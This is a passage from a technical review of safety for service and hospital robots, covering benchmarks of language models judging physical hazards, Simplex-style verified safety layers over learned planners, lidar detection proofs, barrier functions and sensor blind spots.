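The models were much better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it, and a robot must do both. Their accuracy also fell when they had to watch a scene instead of reading about it, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 for GPT-5, and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, the supply robot and a person walking towards it would get 1.95 metres closer, which is more than the whole separation distance.

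These scores are for models from September 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Supporters can also point out that training reduces the weaknesses. Jindal and colleagues trained a model with only 200 additional examples, and it violated the robot's physical limits less often than any other model they tested.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests decisions during a task and so is closer to a robot's real work than a multiple-choice question. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits and trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It must also avoid assigning the action model impossible or unfamiliar tasks, and ask a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous.

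Hansen and Xu report that the new reasoning model did better than its predecessor and other leading models on separate tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They also report that it halted a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and a laser scanner can already stop a robot when someone comes close. The tests that matter most for the argument are those a scanner can't pass. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that even a model that passes them would need further approval, because ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

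### Simple rules over a long conversation

Bajrami and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, argue that a model that can't reliably obey a numerical limit can't be trusted with a vaguer one. They tested four language models by giving them the same five rules for a humanoid. One capped its speed at 30 per cent of maximum when a person was within a metre, and another required it to stop when a person was within half a metre. The others covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the work area.

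Each model then received 100 consecutive scripted commands, along with invented sensor readings, and the team ran 40 such sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. When the team shortened the conversation history to reduce computing costs, the three commercial models showed 42 to 57 per cent fewer behavioural problems overall, yet GPT-4o-mini's average violations per session rose from 3.8 to 7.2. An assessor would therefore have to treat a change in how the software stores a conversation as a change to the robot's safety.

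Some models were also too cautious and kept the robot still when the rules allowed slow movement. Only Gemini consistently reduced the speed to the permitted maximum. A supply robot that would not move near people would be useless in a busy ward, where someone is nearly always within a metre.

The models were small, and larger ones may well do better. But a few lines of ordinary code would have obeyed all five rules every time, given correct readings. Bajrami and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid design, in which ordinary software enforces the numerical limits and the language model handles questions of context. They cite an earlier system, SELP, which translates safety instructions into logical formulas and blocks any plan that breaks them. In simulated drone flights, SELP produced safe plans 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-4 without that restriction.

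### What developers place beneath the model

Google DeepMind proposes using general models alongside conventional safety measures. In the documentation for its newest on-device action model, the company recommends placing a reasoning model above the action model to judge what a situation means, and placing low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force below it, along with functional safety mechanisms designed for the particular robot. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* also called for safety-critical controllers of this kind. Neither document requires every low-level controller to be free of learning, and developers sometimes train the software that keeps a humanoid balanced. The functional safety mechanisms are the closest equivalent to the supply robot's protective stop.

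Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also forbids using the reasoning model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare, so a hospital could not rely on it to stop a supply robot. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes an earlier version, says that the models can detect people entering the work area and stop, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

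One company's recommendations don't establish how Figure, Agility Robotics or 1X design their robots. Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports large advance orders for humanoids that will work alongside people, made by Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X. A robot can work outside a safety cage with or without a conventional stopping system, so the orders don't show which design these companies chose.

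Removing the conventional layer goes much further than adding a general model above it. None of the Google DeepMind documents argues for removal, and neither do Ravichandran and colleagues or Bajrami and colleagues. The best argument for it is probably that a layer that cannot interpret the situation can interfere at the wrong moment, for instance by stopping the robot so abruptly that it spills the coffee it is carrying. But a designer could keep the stop and deal with that danger by making the robot slow down earlier or carry the coffee in a closed cup.

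Koetsier, drawing on an interview with Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. This is a good reason to improve the earlier decisions, but also to keep collision avoidance, since a robot needs it when those decisions fail.

### Good answers and reliable movement

A robot can spill hot coffee on a child even if its model correctly identifies the coffee as dangerous to her. In ASIMOV-2.0, the models gave answers, times and points on an image but did not move a robot. Bajrami and colleagues have so far reported results from text and preliminary results from simulation, and their trials on a physical humanoid are continuing.

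Robots' physical skill is improving quickly but is still uneven. After several hours of training data per task, Google DeepMind's on-device model succeeded in 75.6 per cent of attempts on one robot new to it and 53.3 per cent on another. Its predecessor succeeded in 33.3 and 6.7 per cent. Most such failures injure nobody, but a robot that drops a sock may also drop a hot drink. Timing is also difficult, and Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model identifies the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, that is 48 millilitres too much or too little. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* concludes that, across the field, impressive demonstrations come from machines that are still far from ready for the home.

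Other researchers have begun to test action models directly. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) cites two such tests: HazardArena, which concerns hazards that depend on meaning, and SafeVLA-Bench, which concerns the gap between completing a task and completing it safely.

Supporters of general models can reply that a trial of the whole robot measures its movements directly, so nobody has to infer them from its answers. The results include the effects of slow computation, worn brakes and errors that cancel out or add up. CORE's laboratory trial, for example, exposed errors in locating dangers that a test of the language model alone would have missed. Google DeepMind says it has also tracked collision rates and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions on specific robots. Such trials can also reveal weaknesses in general models. In Liao and colleagues' campus corridor, the single learned network needed far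 more pauses to prevent collisions than rule-based obstacle avoidance did.

Such trials need many runs to demonstrate a low accident rate, and choosing which situations to test is also a serious problem. If the dangers are too varied for engineers to list as rules, they are also too varied to list in a test plan. A robot working in an ordinary hospital would encounter them without anyone having to anticipate them, but the rare ones might not occur for years. Injury reports help because they include accidents that no test designer would have imagined. But most of these accidents happened without a robot present, so the reports are a poor guide to dangers the robot creates, such as parking in front of a fire exit.

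## Supervising learned components with a verified safety layer

A hospital could let a learned model plan the supply robot's route without trusting it, as long as a much simpler program can always stop the robot in time. CORE already works roughly this way, with a fixed controller enforcing limits that a language model generated. This design is meant to combine a learned model's understanding of people with the checkable behaviour of a stopping rule. Whether it succeeds depends on what information passes between the two programs, and especially on whether the learned model can cancel a stop.

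### A capable controller and a simple backup

In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha published in 2001, a complex, unverified controller does the machine's work, and a simple, verified controller can do little except keep the machine safe. A switching rule monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, credits him with pioneering the design.

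On the supply robot, the complex controller would be a learned planner and the simple one would apply the brakes. Suppose the robot is travelling towards a wall at 1.0 metre per second, chooses between the controllers ten times a second, and needs 0.25 metres to brake, ignoring any delay in the brakes. With 0.40 metres left, the planner may drive on because 0.30 metres will remain at the next decision. With 0.34 metres left, only 0.24 metres would remain by then, so the switching rule brakes immediately and the robot stops 0.09 metres from the wall.

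The design works only if a safe action is always available. Engineers have to identify a set of states in which the simple controller can always keep the machine within the set, and the machine has to start in one of those states. For the robot, the set contains every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. Standing still usually keeps the robot in the set, but it isn't a safe option for some machines or in some situations.

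Simplex alone does not solve the problem of missed detections. Its switching rule uses the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that distance comes from a learned detector that has missed a visitor, the robot will appear to have plenty of room, and the backup will not take over.

### A lidar detector with a proof

The safety layer therefore needs its own way of finding obstacles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses Depth Clustering, an existing program that finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry, without training. Like other work supporting rule-based avoidance, the paper argues that a robot can avoid collisions without classifying obstacles.

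A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a different angle. In any one direction, their beams produce a column of points that starts on the floor and continues up whatever stands there. The program moves up the column, calculating the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0° on a level floor and 90° on an upright surface. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, a threshold the team chose, the program treats that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

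For the proof, suppose two successive beams hit an upright surface, and let α be the slope of the line from the last floor point to the first point on the surface. The slope changes by α at the first point and by 90° − α at the second. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. The program therefore can't classify the surface as floor.

Because the beams spread out with distance, a distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. The team calculated the necessary height at each distance and drew a straight line above all the results. The program always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

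y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar, its mounting and the program's settings. With the 64-laser lidar on the roof of a Waymo car, the calculated height stayed below half a metre throughout the sensor's range of 75 metres.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. Every beam that hits something solid must return a strong enough signal, which glass, very dark surfaces, smoke and fog can prevent. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch the beams, and its surface must be steeper than the threshold. At least one beam must also hit the floor in front of the obstacle. On the Waymo car, the nearest point where a beam hits the ground is 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need other sensors. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the guarantee to air taxis and restates the conditions for them. A hospital robot's designer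 would also have to restate them for the robot's sensor and for the building, including any glass doors.

Bansal and his co-authors also tested the program on Waymo recordings of 16 scenes in clear weather. An automatic comparison suggested that the program had missed 163 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The team inspected those 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the program had split in two, which left no real misses. The result agrees with the proof, but the researchers themselves decided which apparent misses counted against their claim, and the count includes repeated views of the same vehicle.

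A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only the step that separates floor from obstacles. The full program then groups the points and filters out noise, and this could remove real detections as well as false ones. An assessor would need a proof for those steps too, or a safety layer that omits them.

### From detection range to a maximum speed

If the robot can detect the lowest relevant obstacle from a known distance, it has to be able to stop within that distance. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, use this to calculate a maximum safe speed. Let D be the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin, L the longest delay before braking and a the deceleration. Setting the stopping distance, vL + v²/(2a), equal to D and solving for the speed gives

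v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

This example uses invented constants, with k equal to 0.1 and b equal to 0.05 metres. A person lying on the floor, 20 centimetres high, satisfies the detection condition up to 1.5 metres away. A margin of 0.2 metres leaves 1.3 metres for stopping. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the maximum safe speed is 1.92 metres per second. If the robot must also detect an outstretched arm 8 centimetres thick, the guaranteed detection distance falls to 0.3 metres and the maximum safe speed to 0.35 metres per second. The hospital therefore has to decide on the smallest relevant obstacle, and it can calculate the maximum safe speed for each choice.

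Bansal's team tested the calculation by simulating a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The calculated limit was 17.71 metres per second, about 64 kilometres an hour, and the team ran 2,400 simulations at starting speeds of 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output. Below the limit, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the start. Above it, they ended in collisions more often. The calculation assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the worst measured computing times add up to nearly 0.05 seconds. Correcting for this lowers the limit only to about 17.4 metres per second.

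In Perception Simplex, the safety layer brakes if its own detector finds an obstacle in the car's path that the learned detector has missed. If the learned detector has reported the obstacle too, the safety layer does nothing, even when the car is about to hit it. Bansal and colleagues defend this rule with the example of a deer on the road. Hitting the deer may be the best available choice if it avoids a worse collision with other vehicles, and the safety layer can't determine whether it would.

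This is a reasonable compromise for a car, but it limits the guarantee to obstacles the learned detector misses. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an object where Elaine Herzberg was walking but mispredicted its path, so a safety layer with this rule would probably have done nothing for most of the 5.6 seconds before the crash. A supply robot at walking pace rarely faces the deer problem, so its safety layer should brake whether or not the learned detector has reported the obstacle.

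### Giving the learned planner a second chance

Perception Simplex can respond to danger only by stopping. It also can't distinguish a car parked in the next lane from one in its own lane, so it sometimes stops unnecessarily. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and their co-authors described in May 2026, is designed to reduce these stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

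The safety layer can send verified constraints to the learned planner. Suppose the planner proposes to drive past a linen trolley at full speed, and the safety layer's checker finds that the robot could not stop in time. The safety layer sends the planner the trolley's position and requests another plan instead of braking at once. If the new plan passes the check, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

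The safety of this procedure does not depend on the quality of the planner. Let S(x) be the set of safe actions in state x, and let Ver(x, a) be the checker's result for action a. The checker is sound if

Ver(x, a) = true implies a ∈ S(x)

A sound checker never passes an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. The robot can carry out only the planner's first proposal, the planner's revised proposal or the backup action. The robot carries out a proposal only if the checker has passed it, so that proposal is in S(x). The backup action is in S(x) because the Simplex condition requires a safe action to be available. Every action the robot carries out is therefore safe.

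The checker must reject any action that leaves the robot with no safe action at the next step, even if the action itself causes no collision. In the earlier example with 0.34 metres left, driving on for another tenth of a second would hit nothing, but the robot could then no longer stop in time. Bansal and colleagues assume that the necessary conditions hold in each state, so engineers would have to establish this for the particular robot. If the checker rejects a plan, a language model that needs four seconds to answer can't supply another within a tenth of a second, so the robot would have to slow down or stop while it waited.

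### Which learned outputs the safety layer may use

In Synergistic Simplex, information also passes from the learned layer to the safety layer. Designers of such systems usually forbid this because an unverified output could undermine a verified one. A learned lane detector helps the safety layer decide how to respond to an obstacle. The car brakes if the obstacle is in its own lane, releases the accelerator if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is further away.

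Bansal and colleagues allow this if the lane detector is independent of the learned obstacle detector. By independent they mean that neither one's output feeds into the other. If the obstacle detector fails but the lane detector is right, no wrong information enters the safety layer, which still catches the missed obstacle:

P(unsafe decision | obstacle detector wrong, lane detector right) = 0

Perception Simplex gives the same guarantee, so within this case the lane information costs no safety.

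They forbid the use of an upstream output, one that feeds into the learned obstacle detector. Suppose a learned program removes reflections from the lidar data, and both the learned detector and the verified one use the result. If the program mistakes a child for a reflection and erases her, both detectors miss her. In symbols, let f_D be the probability that the learned detector's error would lead to an unsafe decision if nothing corrected it, and f_S the probability that the upstream error also corrupts the safety layer. When both learned programs are wrong, the probability of an unsafe decision is

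P(unsafe decision | upstream program wrong, obstacle detector wrong) = f_D × f_S

In Perception Simplex this probability is zero because the verified detector doesn't use the upstream program's output. The paper also excludes outputs that depend on the obstacle detector's results, since feeding them back would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

Even an independent output adds risk when it is wrong at the same time as the obstacle detector. Here f_L is the probability that a lane error leads directly to an unsafe decision, and f_S is now the probability that the error corrupts the safety layer. The right-hand column uses invented values of 0.2 for f_L, 0.9 for f_D and 0.5 for f_S.

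| Design | Probability of an unsafe decision when both detectors are wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f_L | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f_L + f_D × f_S × (1 − f_L) | 0.56 |
| Learned layer alone | f_L + f_D × (1 − f_L) | 0.92 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. But with the invented values, the risk is nearly three times that of Perception Simplex. The true increase depends largely on f_S, which they did not measure.

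### Results in simulation

The team tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the end-to-end network TransFuser++ as the learned layer. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's own lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

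| Design | Own lane: runs with a collision | Neighbouring lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No design collided with the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. Lane information raised the number of completed routes from one in ten runs to seven in ten, a difference that is unlikely to be luck even with so few runs. But the team tested only cases in which the lane detector was right. They did not simulate a wrong lane estimate together with a missed obstacle, where their formulas predict more risk than with Perception Simplex.

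TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from a safety layer, so the team tested replanning with different software in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake. The paper gives no result for the same planner without the link to the safety layer, so it is unclear how much the link helped. The team has not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

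### The same assumptions in a hospital

The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still or move away. That covers many situations on a motorway with separated traffic, but in a hospital corridor people walk towards the robot all the time. The supply robot's designer can account for this by adding the person's walking distance to the stopping distance, as in the protective-zone calculation. Lanes are a harder problem because pedestrians don't keep to them. A visitor one metre to the side of the robot's path, walking at 1.6 metres per second, can be in front of it in just over 0.6 seconds.

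Bansal and colleagues also assume that all sensors work. The self-tests of a safety-rated scanner make this assumption easier to defend for a supply robot than for a research car, but they don't help when a clean glass door returns too little light for the scanner to detect.

The assumption of correct lane detection is less convincing. Bansal and colleagues compare it with the assumption that the brakes work, since a car needs both to drive safely anyway. But engineers can test brakes and calculate their failure rate more easily than they can for a learned detector. Lane errors can also cause harm in a new way. In Perception Simplex, a lane error does not stop the safety layer from braking for an obstacle, but in Synergistic Simplex it can place the obstacle in the wrong lane, so that the car only releases the accelerator and then hits it.

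Independence is the weakest assumption in the CARLA test, because one network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun or an unfamiliar scene could make both wrong at once, even though they meet the paper's definition of independence because neither output feeds into the other. If each were wrong in one scene in 1,000 and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in one scene in a million. If half of the errors had a common cause, both would be wrong in about one scene in 2,000. The theorem would still be true, but it would apply to fewer of the obstacle detector's failures.

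### Adding caution and removing it

A simpler test is whether the learned component can only make the robot more careful. Let v_rule be the speed that the verified layer allows and v_learned the speed that the learned component recommends. If the robot always obeys the lower limit, then

permitted speed = min(v_rule, v_learned) ≤ v_rule

No output from the learned component can raise the speed above v_rule. If a learned detector misses a child, she still has the protection the verified layer gives everyone. The hospital benefits from correct detections without having to prove the detector's accuracy.

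A component that can cancel a stop or shrink a margin is different, because its errors remove protection the robot would otherwise provide. It is part of the safety function, whatever the designer calls it, and its error rate counts towards the required performance level. The distinction applies to the supply robot as follows.

| Learned output | Effect on the robot | Consequence of a wrong output | Part of the safety function? |
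|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a child ahead" | Slows down earlier | A missed child gets the normal distance | No |
| "That is a wet-floor sign" | Lowers the speed limit | A missed sign leaves the normal limit | No |
| "Visitors are queuing here" | Chooses another route | A poor route, with the stopping rule unchanged | No |
| "That is part of the wall" | Shortens the protective zone | The robot gets too close to a person | Yes |
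| "That object is outside the robot's path" | Cancels the stop | The robot may drive into a person | Yes |

By this test, the lane information in Synergistic Simplex belongs to the safety function, since it can replace braking with a milder response. The learned detector in G2-Nav does too, because the fast laser check ignores objects that the detector has already registered. Sending constraints to the planner passes the test, because the robot still can't carry out the new plan unless the verified checker allows it.

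The separation must also cover computing time. A speech program that only recommends lower speeds could still delay a stop by overloading a processor it shares with the safety layer. Perception Simplex assumes that messages between the layers arrive on time and are never lost. On the supply robot, separate hardware for the safety layer would be the obvious way to justify that assumption.

Adding caution also can't solve every problem, because some tasks require the robot to be less cautious. If a learned detector lets the robot drive under a linen trolley, for example, the hospital would need evidence that the detector has a very low error rate, or a robot that is harmless on contact.

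Extra caution can also cause harm. Suppose a nurse is walking half a metre behind the supply robot, both moving at 1.0 metre per second, and a learned detector mistakes a poster for a person. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, she walks into it after 0.75 seconds unless she reacts. A sudden stop can also throw a hot drink off the robot or make a patient who is leaning on it fall. The designer can reserve hard braking for the verified layer and limit how abruptly any learned component may slow the robot. With a limit of 0.5 metres per second squared, the nurse has about 1.4 seconds to react.

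### Slowing down gradually with a control barrier function

Engineers can also design the safety layer itself to intervene gradually. A control barrier function, h, gives each state of the robot a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the supply robot, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus half a metre. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, give the condition that the robot's command must satisfy at every moment:

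L_f h(q) + L_g h(q) u ≥ −γ(h(q))

Here q is the robot's state and u is the command. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. Its first term is the change without any command, and its second is the change the command causes. On the right, γ is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. In the simplest case, it multiplies h by a constant. The robot can then use up its margin no faster than in proportion to what is left, so it slows down as it approaches the edge and never crosses it.

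A program called a safety filter applies the condition by choosing the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed. If the constant is 1 per second, the supply robot may approach an obstacle at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is two metres away and 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. CORE's speed limit of 0.25 times the distance has the same form.

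The brakes have to be strong enough for the robot to follow the rule. In this example, the required deceleration equals the constant times the speed. At 1.0 metre per second, a constant of 1 requires 1 metre per second squared, but a constant of 4 requires 4, twice what the supply robot's brakes can deliver. The calculation also has to allow for moving people. With a constant of 1 and a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the robot would have to start backing away when the person was 2.1 metres away, which may be impossible if someone is standing behind it.

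### Using learned perception to increase caution

Barrier functions normally treat a pot of boiling soup like any other obstacle of the same shape. Zheng and colleagues use learned components and geometric measurements to estimate how dangerous each object is. Their software estimates the risks from the object's moving mass, its height if it could fall, its sharp edges and its heat, then combines them into a score φ between 0 and 1. The safety filter steers the robot away from the object with a strength of 0.5 + 1.2φ.

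The strength never falls below 0.5, and the obstacle map keeps objects that the lidar detects but the software can't match to the camera image. The design therefore comes close to one in which learned components can only add caution. An assessor would still have to check that a strength of 0.5 is enough for a person whom the software wrongly scores as harmless.

So far the team has tested navigation only in simulation. The robot made a wider detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than a system that recognised only the person did. But the software in that simulation found the steam by comparing the camera image with a picture of the same scene without steam, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. When the team raised the requested speed past a stationary object from 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second, the average score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463, although the higher speed means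 16 times the kinetic energy.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) corrects the learned measurement before the controller uses it. The method first compares a network's outputs with the true situation in many conditions. For each output, it then estimates the set of situations that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, suppose a network estimates that a visitor is three metres away, but in poor light it has given such estimates for people as close as 2.2 metres. The robot then behaves as if the visitor were 2.2 metres away.

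Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars that follow the vehicle ahead, using 45 scenarios in which uncorrected perception had led to a safety violation. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and increased driving time by an average of 2.8 per cent. They attribute the 12 failures to situations that their estimated sets had wrongly left out. They used another neural network to learn these sets from data, so the correction has the same kind of weakness as the perception it corrects.

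The method also has trouble when the network misses a person entirely. If the network sometimes reports an empty corridor when someone is there, the set for "empty corridor" has to include a person directly ahead. The robot would then have to move slowly even in empty corridors, unless a separate distance sensor could confirm that nobody was in its path.

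## What fixed rules miss, and robots that cannot safely stop

A verified safety layer protects people only if its sensors detect whatever the robot might hit and stopping makes the robot harmless. Either condition can fail. A flat laser scanner misses anything above or below its beam, and a walking robot may fall over when it stops. Better sensors or a different kind of robot can prevent many of these failures, so not all of them are arguments for learning.

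### Above, below and behind the beam

In *Hallucinating Robots*, Lundell, Verdoja and Kyrki (2018) describe how Care-O-bot 4, a service robot, can fail to detect obstacles even though its three safety laser scanners cover the full circle around it. The beams hit only the thin legs of a table, so the robot can plan a path between them and drive its upper body into the table top. Glass causes a different error. The light passes through it, so the scanner measures the distance to whatever is behind.

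Moving the scanner only changes what it misses. *Parse Geometry from a Line* (2016) simulated scanners at two heights. The one at 20 centimetres missed the seats of chairs, and the one at 80 centimetres missed both seats and low rubbish bins. Safety scanners of this type have to sit close to the ground anyway, according to the industrial case study *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021). Even there, a flat scan can still miss parts of obstacles. *Omobot* (2024) describes a robot that searches rooms for people who have fallen. It had one collision in half an hour, and the paper suggests that a typical cause is that the scanner detects the stem of an office chair but not the wider feet below it.

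A bad case for the supply robot would be a patient sitting against the corridor wall with her leg in plaster, stretched out on a rest 45 centimetres above the floor. A beam at 20 centimetres would hit the chair legs outside the robot's path but pass under her foot, which is in the way.

At the top of a staircase, a horizontal beam hits nothing, so the scanner reports open floor. The designer can add a scanner that points down at the floor ahead. If this scanner is 0.8 metres high and aimed 1.2 metres ahead, its beam travels 1.44 metres to a level floor, or 1.75 metres if it passes the edge and lands on a step 17 centimetres lower. The robot can stop whenever the measured distance is more than, say, 10 centimetres too long, or when no light comes back. *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) lists both tilted scanners and missing returns among the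 established ways of finding drops.

Software that fills gaps in a map can undo this protection. *ArtPlanner* (2023) describes a legged robot exploring an underground station where the platform ended in a sharp drop, with a wall a few metres beyond. Two common ways of filling in unseen ground would have mapped the gap as a flat floor or a gentle slope. A fixed safety margin kept the robot's planned position back from the edge, which according to the paper probably prevented a severe fall.

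| Hazard | Remedy without learning | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Table top, chair seat, outstretched leg | Depth camera, 3D laser or 3D ultrasonic sensor | More sensors and computing to cover every side |
| Glass door | Ultrasonic sensor | Curtains and other soft materials return weaker echoes |
| Downward stairs | Scanner angled at the floor | Wet or shiny floors can cause false stops |
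| Hand or foot beside the wheels | Laser line on the floor, monitored by a camera | Litter also stops the robot |

Care-O-bot's three depth cameras cover about a quarter of the circle around it, so covering every side would take about a dozen. A 3D laser on top of a robot has a wider view, but *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) points out that the robot's body often hides the floor just in front of it. The paper suggests adding depth cameras that face the floor. Software can fit a flat plane to their measurements and treat whatever sticks out from it as an obstacle, again without training.

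To avoid the extra cameras, Lundell and his co-authors trained a neural network on 27,904 pairs of laser scans and depth images to estimate from a table's legs where its top would be. They intended these estimates to supplement the scan. If the robot always uses the shorter of the scanned and estimated distances, a wrong estimate can only make it more careful. However, they report the network's average error in distance, not how often it overlooks a table, so a designer could not rely on it as the only protection against hitting table tops.

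*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2025) examines the area right beside a factory vehicle, where a dropped tool or a worker's foot may be too low or too close for the main sensors to detect. The simplest method in the paper projects a red laser line onto the floor, and a camera checks the line 50 times a second for gaps of more than about 5 millimetres. In laboratory tests, it detected all medium and large objects, including body parts, but occasionally missed very thin ones such as rubber bands and zip ties. The method uses no trained model, but the inexpensive hobby computer it runs on would not qualify for a safety function.

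### Test objects for a public park

Besides the squatting child, Memmesheimer and colleagues made three test objects for the litter-collecting robot: a standing child one metre tall, built from a cylinder on top of a cone; a hiking pole 2 centimetres thick; and the leg of a charcoal grill, represented by a chrome pipe 1.1 centimetres thick. The robot's depth camera detected the standing child but not the grill leg. Safety laser scanners also have trouble detecting thin, shiny pipes, because the pipes have little surface to hit and reflect most of the light away from the sensor.

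The pole and the grill are examples of how a robot can injure people without touching them. If the robot knocks away the pole, the person leaning on it may fall, and if it pushes over the grill, it scatters burning coals. The robot's safety-rated bumper stops it only after contact, and a force that is harmless to a shin may still be enough to tip a grill.

The sweeping robot in the underpass had a certified laser scanner and stopped in time when tested with the standard black cylinder. The library robot stood still, so it needed no collision test. All the safety tests took place in controlled areas, and the panel did not repeat them in public because the robots had not changed. The surroundings had changed, however, and people on a real lawn move and are not shaped like the test cylinder.

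### When the robot has to know what it has detected

Assuming the worst about every object can make recognition unnecessary, but for some tasks and some people that assumption is costly.

Shih and colleagues want their vehicle to drive over small debris but stop for a hand, a foot or a fallen worker. Their second method estimates an object's height from how it shifts the laser line, with a typical error of 18 millimetres, and their rules class objects under 50 millimetres as small. A hand lying flat on the floor is only about 30 millimetres high, so a rule based on height alone would let the vehicle drive over it. Their third method uses a trained detector to identify the object, and they report a perfect score on their test images. But their list of things the vehicle may drive over includes gloves, so the detector would have to distinguish an empty glove from one with a hand in it. The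 factory could avoid that risk by making the vehicle stop for everything, but someone would then have to clear even small debris such as washers.

The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, already includes a test cylinder that represents a person lying on the floor, and a truck can stop for it without identifying the obstacle. Recognition matters more for what the robot does next. A supply robot that mistakes a patient who has fainted for a dropped laundry bag may drive around her or wait for someone to move her, when it should call a nurse.

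Assuming the worst is less practical for a running child. When the supply robot travels at 1.0 metre per second, its normal zone is about a metre too short. A learned detector could lengthen the zone whenever a child is near, but that doesn't help a child it misses. If the hospital relies on the detector to protect running children, missed detections count as failures of a safety function, even though the detector only adds caution. If the hospital instead assumes that anyone might run, the robot could travel at no more than 0.53 metres per second with the 1.77-metre zone, and a 200-metre delivery would take over six minutes instead of just over three.

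Memmesheimer and colleagues noticed that the litter-collecting robot sometimes turned so sharply that people had to get out of its way quickly, and a wheelchair user can't step aside. A fixed rule can deal with this. A robot 0.6 metres wide and 0.9 metres long sweeps a circle with a radius of 0.54 metres as it turns on the spot, so its corners swing out 24 centimetres beyond its sides. The designer can forbid the turn unless the whole circle is clear, which protects everyone and doesn't require the robot to recognise who is nearby. It is harder to make sure that a wheelchair user can get past the robot. When the sweeping robot turned at the end of its lane, it left a passage about 60 centimetres wide beside the wall, enough for most people on foot but too narrow for many wheelchairs. A robot that recognised the wheelchair could back up to a wider place, but one that only followed its stopping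 rule would stop safely and block the wheelchair user's way.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A wheeled robot can therefore inconvenience people by stopping, but with a legged robot the stop itself is dangerous. Ding and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, built a conventional protective stop around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, to find out exactly where certification fails.

The robot carries a small cube between two stations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain (a set of parallel light beams) guards the open side. If someone interrupts a beam, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The radio link uses a safety protocol that numbers and checks every message. If no valid message arrives for too long, the robot has to stop on its own.

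| Step | Time | Do established methods cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the interruption | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms | Yes |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a stand | 0.3–1.0 s | No |

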